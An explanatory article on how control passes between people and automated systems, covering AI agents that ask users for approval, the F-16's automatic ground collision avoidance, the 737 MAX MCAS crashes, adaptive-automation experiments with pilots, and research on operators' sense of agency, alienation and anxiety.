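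Some companies have moved away from a uniform yes-or-no request. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person to change its details or add context. Making those changes without thinking is harder than clicking yes, because the person has to supply part of the answer.

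## Machines that take control without being asked

Approval and a veto window both require a person who can respond. A fighter pilot who has passed out in a dive cannot, and one who has lost track of the ground may not know there is a decision to make. For such moments, engineers have built machine-initiated takeovers, in which the machine triggers the transfer of control. Two aircraft systems that act without being asked entered service in the 2010s. One has saved the lives of F-16 pilots, while the other, on the Boeing 737 MAX, helped cause two crashes that killed 346 people.

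### Sharing control and trading it

A human and a machine share control when both act on the same thing at the same time, and trade control when one hands over to the other. Inagaki's 2003 chapter on adaptive automation describes several ways of sharing. Power steering adds to the driver's own force, a lane-keeping system does part of the steering, and cruise control manages the speed while the driver steers. A pilot trades control with an autopilot by switching it on after take-off and off before landing.

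When control passes between a person and a machine, the person may believe the machine is in control while the machine operates as if the person is. When both act at once, they may push in opposite directions, and the person may feel the result without realizing that the machine is causing part of it.

Either the human can trigger a transfer of control, which is called adaptable automation, or the machine can, which is called adaptive automation. Ideally, an adaptive system would step in when it detected that the operator was overloaded. But the signals it would rely on, such as heart rate and eye movements, are noisy and vary from person to person, as Vogl, Atchley and colleagues explain in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The F-16's system avoids this problem by monitoring the aircraft instead of the pilot,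 so it can step in when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, whatever the reason.

### The F-16's last-second recovery

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious from the forces of a hard turn. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is meant to prevent them. Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how it works:

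1. The navigation system places the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. The computer projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby ground, based on where the aircraft is and how it is manoeuvring.
4. It compares the path with the profile to see whether a crash is imminent, allowing for errors in the map, the aircraft's position and its own prediction of the recovery.
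5. If the aircraft is almost out of time, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

The hardest decision was when to start the recovery. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that pulled them up too early would spoil their missions. In test flights in 1997, pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, so the engineers could tell whether the pilots had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

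The results led to the rule that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. Engineers call this interval the nuisance budget. Earlier attempts had used height above the ground, but time worked better because it accounts for how fast the aircraft is approaching and how sharply it can turn away. At 900 kilometres per hour, an aircraft covers 375 metres in 1.5 seconds, and all the errors in the map and the prediction have to fit within that margin.

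The engineers gave the machine more authority so that it would interrupt the pilot less. They could not rely on a warning, because even a pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least 2 seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery. A useful warning would therefore have to sound at least half a second before the pilot would consider it justified, and pilots switch off systems that keep bothering them. Niedober and colleagues conclude that only an automatic recovery could avoid being a nuisance.

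The designers ranked their requirements for Auto GCAS. The system must first do no harm, then not impede the pilot, and only then avoid a collision. Collision avoidance comes last because the system can't save pilots who have switched it off.

In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. That record is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1 in 560 at the usual 95% confidence level, and it does not show how reliable the system is in conditions the tests left out.

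### Thirty years of resistance

Engineers began work on Auto GCAS in 1984, but the Air Force did not put it into regular service until 2014, partly because of money. For its first decade or so, the system mainly supported other flight tests. By 1996 the American funding had run out and the team had to look abroad for partners, which led to Sweden joining. In 2003 the US Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. A study then found that the rate of crashes into terrain had not changed despite several new warning systems, and that fighters could meet the target only with automatic recovery.

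Attitudes mattered too. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that some decision makers still believed that good pilots don't crash. There was a saying that flying into terrain "weeds out the weak". Several test pilots said the system would help their colleagues but that they would not need it themselves. Rumours did further damage, including a false claim that Auto GCAS had failed to prevent the crash of an aircraft that did not have it.

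Even good pilots can crash. Major Aaron George, a test pilot at Edwards Air Force Base in California, died in 2001 when he flew into terrain with a photographer on board. Air Force Reserve Command quotes a later commander of his squadron as saying that an automatic recovery system could have saved them both, but their jet did not have one.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with Auto GCAS to find out what changed pilots' minds. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* reports that the most important reason for trusting the system was that it avoided false activations. The pilots valued that it was reliable in tests and made the same manoeuvre they would have made. They also liked being able to see a recovery coming. Two arrowheads, called chevrons, move towards each other on the pilot's display and meet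 when the recovery begins.

Koltai and colleagues asked the same pilots to plot their trust against the system's capability. Most of the 11 who did so began with too little trust and ended slightly below the ideal line. About 65% of pilots said the highest level they would be comfortable with for this system was level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts and then always informs the human. So did 80% of the 15 engineers in the companion study.

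Once pilots accept the system, they may start to take more risks. Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower because of it. Pilots might also use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could fly. The test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default, because the display prepares pilots for a recovery but may also encourage risky flying.

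These interviews are better evidence about how trust can develop than about how many pilots trust the system. The participants had helped to develop or test it, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have made their answers too positive. Ordinary squadron pilots might have reacted differently.

The evidence that Auto GCAS saves lives is stronger. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, the highest official count. In an earlier article, AFRL counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed rescue in July 2020.

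Several air forces now want a system that the Americans once struggled to fund. On 2 December 2026, the Israeli news site Walla reported that Israel was spending tens of millions of dollars to buy it for its F-16s. After a Taiwanese F-16 crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster installation, according to the Liberty Times (2026). Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to install a version on its Super Hornets and Growlers. These decisions show that governments want the system, but they are weaker evidence of whether pilots do.

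### The 737 MAX and MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose up at steep angles. Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. A sensor on the side of the nose measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing had not told pilots that they were sharing control with the system.

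On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, the aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS, an automated flight control system, used only one on any flight. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain brought it back up with the electric trim switches, which also move the stabilizer. Five seconds after he released the switches, MCAS could act again. He countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who used the switches too briefly to undo each movement. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

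Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manual and the pilots' training, and the Indonesian investigators listed this omission among the contributing factors. Pilots also could not stop MCAS by pulling back on the control column, a natural response that had stopped the automatic trim from pushing the nose down on earlier 737s.

A 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board examined why Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would cope. Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots reacted to an unwanted movement of the stabilizer, but had not simulated the false sensor reading that might cause it. In the real aircraft, the same bad sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to find the cause among several alarms.

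A different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft the day before the Lion Air crash. They turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches, adjusted the stabilizer by hand and reached Jakarta safely. They had never heard of MCAS either, but they had a third pilot in the cockpit.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 had more information, because after the Lion Air crash Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told airlines about the fault and the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS soon after take-off. According to the 2022 final report by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, the crew used the switches. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the stabilizer kept them from turning the trim wheel by hand. The flight data indicate that they turned the electric trim back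 on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. American investigators objected that the report did not sufficiently cover the crew's handling of the aircraft, including their failure to reduce the engines' thrust.

### What made the difference

The two systems have different purposes, so their outcomes are not a controlled comparison. But their designs differ at nearly every point where a takeover can go wrong.

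| | F-16 Auto GCAS | MCAS as first built |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The predicted path meets the ground and time has almost run out | One sensor reports a steep angle |
| Action | Rolls level and pulls up | Pushes the nose down |
| Result of a false activation | Usually an unwanted climb | A dive, possibly close to the ground |
| Ending | Returns control when the danger has passed | Pauses when the pilot trims against it, then can start again |
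| What pilots know | They train with it and can see a recovery coming | Manuals and training left it out |
| How pilots can stop it | An override, or switching it off beforehand | Switches that also disable the electric trim |

The accidents began because MCAS relied on one sensor. If it had compared the two sensors and stayed inactive when they disagreed, neither crew would have had to counteract it. The pilots could correct one movement by MCAS, but the fault became fatal because the movements kept recurring. The Lion Air captain undid one after another, but a single lapse by the crew was enough to cause the crash.

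I think secrecy about MCAS explains less than these two factors, although it was harder to excuse. One crew survived without knowing about MCAS, while the Ethiopian crew died despite having received instructions. Knowing about the system would probably have helped the Lion Air crew diagnose the problem sooner, but the Ethiopian crew also needed a way to stop it that still worked at high speed.

The direction in which an error moves the aircraft also matters. An unnecessary pull-up can ruin an attack run or expose a pilot to enemy fire, but it usually takes the aircraft away from the ground, whereas a false activation of MCAS moved it towards the ground. In the expected-cost calculation, a false activation could count as heavily as the accident MCAS was meant to help prevent, and Boeing let one faulty part trigger it.

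The FAA required changes to all of this before it let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can't move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. Pilots must train for it. The FAA still allows MCAS to act without asking, so it evidently objected only to how the system took control.

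### Asking pilots before taking a task

Vogl and colleagues tested less dramatic takeovers, in which a computer relieves a busy pilot of part of the work. Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, following radio instructions, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel levels. The computer could take over any of these tasks, but it performed only about as well as a novice or slightly better. It used a model of how demanding each combination of tasks was to determine when to step in, so the experiment did not depend on physiological measurements of the pilots.

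Each pilot worked for 10 minutes under each of four arrangements. With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest giving a task to the computer or taking it back, and the pilot decided whether to do so. With forced handoffs, the computer moved tasks back and forth by itself, and the pilot could not override it. With a transparent display, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the computer would step in, and let pilots adjust some of the computer's decisions. The opaque display did not have this panel.

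The researchers combined several measures each of workload, situation awareness and trust. The table gives the effect of each design choice as η² (eta squared), the share of the relevant variation associated with that choice, from 0 to 1. By a common convention, 0.14 or more is a large effect.

| Outcome | Voluntary or forced handoff | Transparent or opaque display |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.35 |
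| Situation awareness | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Trust | 0.34 | 0.11 (not significant) |

The clearest result is that pilots understood more of what was going on when they decided on the handoffs. On questions about this, they scored an average of 0.84 out of 1 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones. But one of the questions was about which tasks the computer had recently controlled, and people find it easier to remember a switch they pressed themselves. With voluntary handoffs, pilots also did much better at the radio task, but slightly worse on questions about immediate details, such as which lights were on.

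The evidence that trust improved comes mostly from where the pilots looked. While the computer was running the fuel task, they spent about 13% of their viewing time on it if they had agreed to the handoff, compared with 26% if they had not. Vogl and colleagues interpret less watching as more trust. This is reasonable, but because the computer made mistakes, less watching could also be complacency. The pilots' own ratings of trust did not differ significantly.

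The report also concludes that transparent displays raised workload because pilots had one more panel to read. This agrees with some other research on information overload, but the report's own data seem to contradict it. On average, pilots multitasked more efficiently and responded better to the warning lights with the transparent display. The report also says the opaque display helped pilots anticipate what would happen next, but their average scores for this were 0.63 with the transparent display and 0.29 with the opaque one. The researchers may have reversed a scale somewhere. Until they explain the discrepancy, the finding is weak support for hiding information from pilots. Pilots also rated their workload about the same with either display.

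The experiment has other limits. Twenty-four people is a small sample, 10 minutes is a short time to develop trust, and nobody could crash. The forced handoffs were also unusually rigid, since pilots could neither refuse nor reverse them.

### When a takeover is safe and accepted

The Army aviators preferred to keep a choice that F-16 test pilots were willing to give up, probably because of the timing. The aviators were awake, working and able to answer a suggestion, so a forced handoff took away a decision they could have made. Auto GCAS acts only after an attentive pilot would have acted. Drivers in Inagaki's simulator similarly accepted automatic braking but resisted a computer that blocked their steering. Vogl and colleagues recommend asking for consent before ordinary handoffs and forcing a takeover only in emergencies such as an imminent collision. They also recommend giving the pilot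 a clear reason for a forced takeover and a quick way to take back control.

Acting late makes a takeover acceptable, but it leaves little room for error. AFRL expects Auto GCAS to prevent 98% of the F-16's fatal crashes into terrain. Preventing the rest might require starting recoveries earlier, which would annoy more pilots and lead some to switch the system off. Letting the system miss a few crashes can save more lives overall if it keeps pilots using it.

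A takeover also has to be safe when it is a mistake. Checking one sensor against another makes false activations rarer, and limiting the size, duration and repetition of the machine's action gives the pilot a chance to recover from those that still occur. An override helps only if a frightened person can find it and it works in the conditions that triggered the takeover. The cutout switches on the Ethiopian aircraft did not fully meet these requirements.

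Pilots are more likely to accept a takeover if they know what it will feel like. The F-16's recovery is a manoeuvre that pilots already use, and the test pilots experienced it many times before they came to trust it. A crew that first meets a system during an emergency has to work out what the system is doing while resisting it.

Auto GCAS meets all of these conditions, so its record can't show which of them a designer could safely leave out. Pilots who trust the system may also fly lower, which would erode some of the safety it provides. Koltai and colleagues propose a simulator experiment that would give the chevrons to only some pilots and measure whether those pilots fly closer to the ground.

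## Why people become anxious when a machine acts for them

The F-16 test pilots came to trust a machine that takes the controls, but they had felt it recover the aircraft many times and could see each recovery coming. Most operators have neither advantage. In a longer account of how automation alienates its users, Sheridan warned that such people might become "mystified and anxious."

### Sheridan's forms of alienation

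In 1980 Sheridan published "Computer Control and Human Alienation" in *MIT Technology Review*. As he later summarized it, users often did not understand how automation worked or why it did what it did, and so did not quite trust it. His 1988 lecture lists six forms of alienation, and a later list in *Automation* adds more, including the threat of unemployment. The table sorts the main forms by the cause of anxiety each suggests.

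| Possible cause of anxiety | Forms of alienation on Sheridan's lists | What the operator might worry about |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Not understanding what the machine will do next | An action that nobody expected |
| Weaker sense of agency | Losing hands-on contact with the work; feeling enslaved by the machine | No longer being the one who acts |
| Responsibility without control | Abandoning responsibility for what the machine does | Blame for something the operator could not prevent |
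| Threats to skill, status and employment | Losing skills and identity; feeling inferior to the machine; losing the job | Becoming unnecessary |

Sheridan did not propose these four causes, and some of his items fit them only loosely. Others, such as an uneven workload and less contact with colleagues, do not fit at all. Alienation is broader than anxiety, since an alienated worker may just be bored or resentful. In the 1988 list, Sheridan mentions anxiety only in connection with not understanding the machine. An operator may even abandon responsibility to escape anxiety.

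### Not knowing what the machine will do

The best evidence that automation confuses the people supervising it comes from airline cockpits. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, define an automation surprise as an event in which the automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Pilots describing these incidents asked questions like "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" One complaint was "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

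A surprise begins when the crew's understanding of the system stops matching its settings. Sarter and Woods (1993) give an example in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. Air traffic control told a crew to level off at about 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the pilots did not update the cruise altitude in the flight computer. The aircraft then stayed level past the point where it should have started to descend. By the time the pilots had worked out why, their speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

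Such incidents were common. In an earlier survey by Earl Wiener, about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year's experience of the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20% said there were modes or features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods put the same statements to 737-300 pilots and got similar results. When asked for examples, the pilots supplied 28 reports of mode changes that nobody had commanded, most often because the system was protecting the aircraft from flying too fast or too slowly. Only 135 of the 887 pilots who received the questionnaire replied, and those with an incident to report had more reason to reply.

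Woods and Sarter conclude that surprises are most likely when a machine acts without having just been told to, its operator has gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. A machine with more authority will more often act without being told to, but a designer can still improve the operator's understanding and the machine's feedback.

All this is evidence of surprise, not anxiety. Crews usually discover their misunderstanding only when the aircraft does something odd. Until then they have no reason to worry, because they don't know that their explanation for what they see is wrong. Unpredictability should therefore cause anxiety mainly in operators who know they don't understand the machine, such as beginners and people it has surprised before.

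Some evidence comes from pilots new to an automatic flight system. In a 2012 study, 60% of pilots did not feel comfortable with their understanding of such a system until they had flown with it in regular service for about three months. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that William Bramble, an accident investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cited the study in a talk about Asiana Flight 214.

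### A pilot without his usual guidance

Lee Kang Kuk, who was flying the Boeing 777 that crashed at San Francisco in July 2013, was an experienced captain learning a new aircraft under an instructor's supervision. The airport's glideslope, a radio signal that shows pilots whether they are on the right descent path, was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent largely by looking outside. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, Lee had never made a visual approach in the 777 without a glideslope except in a simulator, and he felt "stressed" about it.

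Lee told investigators he was "very concerned" about his ability to perform the approach, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. He found it stressful to control the aircraft's path exactly, but other crews had been landing this way, so he felt he couldn't say he was unable to do it. He also feared the lights beside the runway, which turn red one by one as an aircraft gets too low. Bramble said Lee believed a fourth red light would make him fail his training flight or lead someone to report him to his supervisors.

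Lee was anxious about flying without a machine's help. Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. This may well have made him less confident without the usual guidance. The airline's chief 777 pilot could not explain Lee's stress and pointed out that Lee had flown nearly 10,000 hours, but supervising an autopilot is poor practice for judging a descent by eye.

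The automatic throttle, by contrast, did not worry Lee. He thought it was always working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilot worried about landing before crash in San Francisco* (2013), but he had put it into the mode that does not control airspeed. The right approach speed was 137 knots, and the aircraft had slowed to 110 by the time the instructor called out "speed", 90 feet above the ground. The instructor had not noticed the low speed for about 17 seconds, and Lee had not noticed it for at least 24. The aircraft hit a seawall, and three passengers died. A ground instructor said he had warned a class that included Lee about this exception in how the throttle works.

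By the time Lee described his feelings, the plane had crashed and he had reason to stress how hard the approach had been. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* attributes the poor monitoring of airspeed to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, and it did not find that anxiety caused the accident. Still, the case is a reason not to treat anxiety as a measure of danger, because Lee worried about the part of the task he knew was difficult when a system he thought he understood posed the greater risk.

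### Feeling less like the one who acts

An operator can predict a machine's actions perfectly and still not feel that they are causing them. The feeling of causing an action and its effects is called the sense of agency, and it differs from the sense that one's own body is moving. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the brains of conscious patients, they made complex movements that looked voluntary, but they told him that they had not done them and that he had "pulled it out" of them.

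Researchers can ask people how much they felt in control, but the answers depend on what people notice and are willing to say. An indirect measure is intentional binding, the tendency to judge one's own action and its effect as closer together in time than they really are. In the experiment that introduced it, people pressed a key that produced a tone 250 milliseconds later. They judged the keypress to be 15 milliseconds later, and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, than when each occurred alone, so the interval seemed to last 189 milliseconds. When a magnetic pulse to the brain caused the movement instead, the interval seemed to last 308 milliseconds.

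*Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) reviews these results and presents binding as a promising way to study operators. It also cites evidence that people bind two events because they believe one caused the other, whether or not they intended it. If so, binding may sometimes change without a change in the sense of agency.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested whether automation weakens the effect. Thirteen people at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them with particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft. Whenever another aircraft appeared in its path, someone or something had to choose a new heading, enter it and press a button to carry it out. The computer always detected the conflict, but the rest of the work varied:

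| Arrangement | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and entry | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message reporting whether the manoeuvre had worked arrived 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command, and the participant estimated the delay. After nine trials with each arrangement, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvres.

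With each step towards full automation, the delays seemed longer to participants and their ratings fell. The lower ratings were partly accurate, since people were doing less. But in the third arrangement, participants pressed the same button as under full operator control, and nothing happened until they did, yet they felt less like the cause. This is close to an arrangement in which a person approves a machine's choice. That person can still stop the choice, but apparently feels less like its author than someone who made it.

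Some of the evidence from this study is weaker than it looks. Automation had no significant effect on the estimates at the shortest delay. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding depends on the delays people expect in a given task, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. Under full automation, participants timed the delay from a light and a sound rather than from their own keypress, so that condition differed in more than the amount of automation. The estimates and the ratings had an average correlation of −0.84, but each person supplied only four pairs of values, and two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly even if they had little else in common.

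Other experiments support the idea that choosing matters to people's sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2022 review, describes one in which people felt more agency the more options they had, and least when they had only one. In another, people who acted under coercive orders felt less agency than those who chose freely, and the people who gave the orders felt less than when they acted themselves. People who instruct a machine may feel a similar loss, although someone who coerces another person has other reasons to disown the act.

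An ONERA team also varied authority directly. Participants helped a robot reach a target and avoid obstacles in a simple video game. The robot could do this by itself, but participants could change its speed and direction if they thought it was doing badly. The team gave them 30%, 50% or 70% of the authority over its movements. It also varied how long the robot took to respond to a command (0.4 or 1 second) and whether the display showed the automation's commands.

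People's sense of control depended on how much authority they had and how well the task went. Neither the response delay nor the information about the robot's intentions made a difference. Berberian and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and their summary omits the number of participants and the size of the effects, so small benefits of feedback remain possible. If the result holds, explaining what a machine is about to do may make it more predictable without making its operator feel more in control. Because that feeling also seems to depend partly on success, an operator might feel in control for months while the system runs smoothly, then lose that feeling in the first emergency.

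None of these experiments measured anxiety, and a weaker sense of agency could raise or lower it. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) notes that the sense of agency is linked to feelings of responsibility and regret, so someone who does not feel like the cause of an action may worry less about it. Not feeling like the cause is more likely to be uncomfortable if the person knows that others will treat them as the cause anyway.

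### Answering for what one cannot control

*Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues, 2012) bases the design of shared control on ability, authority, control and responsibility, and looks for a balance among them as work moves between human and machine. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) similarly calls for consistency among the four.

A plant operator who has two seconds to veto a machine's action has the authority to refuse it but not enough time to judge it, and so has little real control. If the company still holds the operator responsible for every action that goes ahead, the operator's responsibility exceeds their control. The company could lengthen the window, or it could admit that the machine is making the decision and hold whoever configured it responsible. Adding another warning to the operator's manual would not correct the imbalance.

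The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for an automated system's accident. The operator protects the reputation of the technology and the organization behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused crew stalled the aircraft while flying it by hand. Elish argues that blaming the pilots drew attention away from an automated system that had left them poorly prepared to take over.

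The officer who faced a reprimand after a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F-18 also fits the description. Asiana 214 is a harder case. The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists four failings, all by the crew. The agency treated the complexity of the automatic throttle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately, as only a contributing factor. A ground instructor at the airline had called the throttle's behaviour an "anomaly", but the airline neither changed its manuals nor asked Boeing about it. However, the pilots had a working airspeed display and could have abandoned the landing much earlier, so they had far more control than a person serving as a true crumple zone would.

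In his 2014 article, Sheridan explains why blame is hard to assign. If hardware fails, investigators can usually detect it and blame the machine or its makers. More often the cause is a mixture of odd weather or traffic, software that wasn't designed for quite that situation, and a slight misunderstanding about what the automation knew or was doing. He wanted system developers to have a clear policy on who has authority and who is responsible.

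An operator who foresees this has good reason to be anxious, but that is an argument rather than a finding. Elish's cases are evidence of how people assign blame after an accident, not of how operators feel beforehand. Lee feared that someone would report him, but for his own flying rather than for a machine's decision. Other operators may be quite relaxed because they have abandoned responsibility for what the robot does, which is the last item on Sheridan's 1988 list. Testing the argument would require varying an operator's control and accountability separately and measuring anxiety under each combination.

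### Skill, status and the job itself

A machine can also threaten its operator's standing at work. *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) describes what happened when several large organizations computerized their work. A bill collector with more than ten years' experience had prided himself on knowing his accounts and persuading people to pay. After a computer began assigning accounts at random, he felt anyone could do the job. An airline pilot was bored and angry at having to "babysit a control panel".

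People tried to get some control back. A data analyst at a bank kept parallel records and recalculated figures by hand before she used them, which made a report take almost twice as long. She felt she did not understand the data until she worked through the numbers herself. Bill collectors entered work they had not done. Newspaper workers talked through the night about how to make the system fail. Six months after a new calculation program was installed in one bank department, none of the 20 credit analysts had used it, and one asked why he should let it do his thinking for him.

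These reactions range from distrust to sabotage, and few are clearly anxiety. The analyst's double-checking comes closest to operator anxiety, because she did not know what the system was doing with numbers she had to put in a report. But she also had good reason to distrust it, since it sometimes mangled or lost her data. Zuboff does report anxiety among clerks. Their workload had grown with the new technology, and they became anxious when the computer slowed down or failed. Like the Asiana pilot, they were uneasy because a machine they depended on was not working.

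Zuboff also suspected that the abstractness of computerized work was itself stressful. A linotype operator used to see each line of type as soon as she made it. At a terminal, she typed letters and did not know where they went. Zuboff called this idea tentative. It rests on early interviews, and the workers' employers had often also increased the workload, monitored people more closely and isolated them from colleagues, any of which could cause stress. Her observations are good evidence that such reactions occur, but not of how common the reactions are or which change caused them.

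Status can matter even when nobody's skill is at stake. At Volvo's plant in Kalmar, Sweden, a computer flashed a red light at assembly workers when it detected a quality problem. The workers insisted that a foreman do this instead. They could argue with a foreman or explain themselves, but the light implied they were at fault and gave them no way to respond. This may be what Sheridan meant by workers who feel that the machine is enslaving them rather than the other way round.

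Fear of unemployment is separate from operator anxiety, which concerns what a machine does in a person's name. Zuboff found that some managers and professionals resisted computers because they feared their contribution would come to seem dispensable. This fear may even grow as the machine improves, while worry about its mistakes should shrink. Researchers who asked only whether automation made people anxious would mix the two.

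Automation does not always have these effects. Haddad and Senter (2017), in *The Relationship of Technology to Workers' Alienation*, identify two opposing themes in twentieth-century research. One, which goes back to Karl Marx, emphasized the damage technology does to workers. The other includes the work of the sociologist Robert Blauner, who in 1964 compared four American industries and found less alienation in highly automated chemical plants than on car assembly lines. The chemical workers monitored a largely automatic process but could move around the plant and set much of their own pace. By contrast, Zuboff's bill collectors sat at a screen all day while the computer sent them one account after another.

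## What studies of this anxiety have measured

Sheridan warned about this anxiety but offered no measurements of it. Six years after his article on alienation, two business researchers, Minch and Ray (1986), tried to measure alienation with a questionnaire. In *Alienation and Computer User Attitudes*, they asked 257 students how far they agreed with statements such as "I don't understand computer output" and "I feel that I control computers rather than computers control me".

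Minch and Ray expected six kinds of alienation, but the students' answers fell mainly into two groups, feelings about using a computer oneself and opinions about what computers do to society. Within the first group, feeling powerless and failing to understand formed separate clusters. This is some evidence that losing control and lacking understanding are different problems, as Sheridan's lists imply. But none of the 22 statements in the final scale mentions anxiety, and the students were describing computers they used themselves, not machines that acted for them.

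To measure anxiety more directly, researchers can ask people how they feel, record signals from their bodies or watch what they do.

### Asking people how they feel

The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory is a questionnaire that separates state anxiety, which a person feels at a given moment, from trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to feel anxious. An anxious person may score high on trait anxiety regardless of the machine, so to measure a machine's effect, researchers need to check whether state anxiety changes when the machine changes.

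A state anxiety score does not show what a person is anxious about. The Robot Anxiety Scale is more specific, with questions about fear of robots, discomfort in dealing with them and the threat they seem to pose. But someone who finds robots unsettling in general may not be worried about what a particular robot will do next.

Questions also have to cover the right period. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (Bassi, Orso and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 studies of collaborative robots, or cobots, which share a workspace with people instead of operating behind a fence. In one of the studies, people read scenarios and then filled in the Perceived Stress Scale, which covers the previous month, so their answers were unlikely to show the effect of what they had just read.

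In the Self-Assessment Manikin, people choose pictures instead of words to show how pleasant they feel, how aroused they are and how much they feel in control. Anxiety is usually unpleasant and arousing and comes with little sense of control, so the three answers together are more informative than any one alone.

### Recording bodily signals

Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, and people sweat more when they are aroused. Researchers separate the slow drift in skin conductance from the short peaks that follow particular events, such as a robot arm starting to move.

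Another signal is the variation in the intervals between heartbeats, which tends to decrease under stress. A common measure of this variation is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. For intervals of 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds, the differences are 50 and −60, so the result is √3,050, or about 55 milliseconds.

Sensors can record these signals throughout a task without interrupting it, and they may pick up reactions that people don't notice or would rather not admit. But the signals show arousal, not its cause or whether it is unpleasant. A passenger's heart might speed up in an automated car because the car is about to overtake, the passenger is enjoying the ride or a phone has just rung.

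Even reviewers of this research can find it hard to tell what a signal measures. Bassi and colleagues list brain recordings from one experiment with a collaborative robot as a measure of anxiety, but later say the same recordings were used to predict workload.

### Watching what people do

An anxious operator may check the displays repeatedly, keep a hand over the controls or override the machine. Fear can also make people avoid touching a robot, according to earlier research cited in *Requirements for Virtual Reality-Based Trainings of Human-Robot Interaction* (2024). In another experiment in the review by Bassi and colleagues, people made more restless movements and self-touching gestures when a cobot helped them than when a person did.

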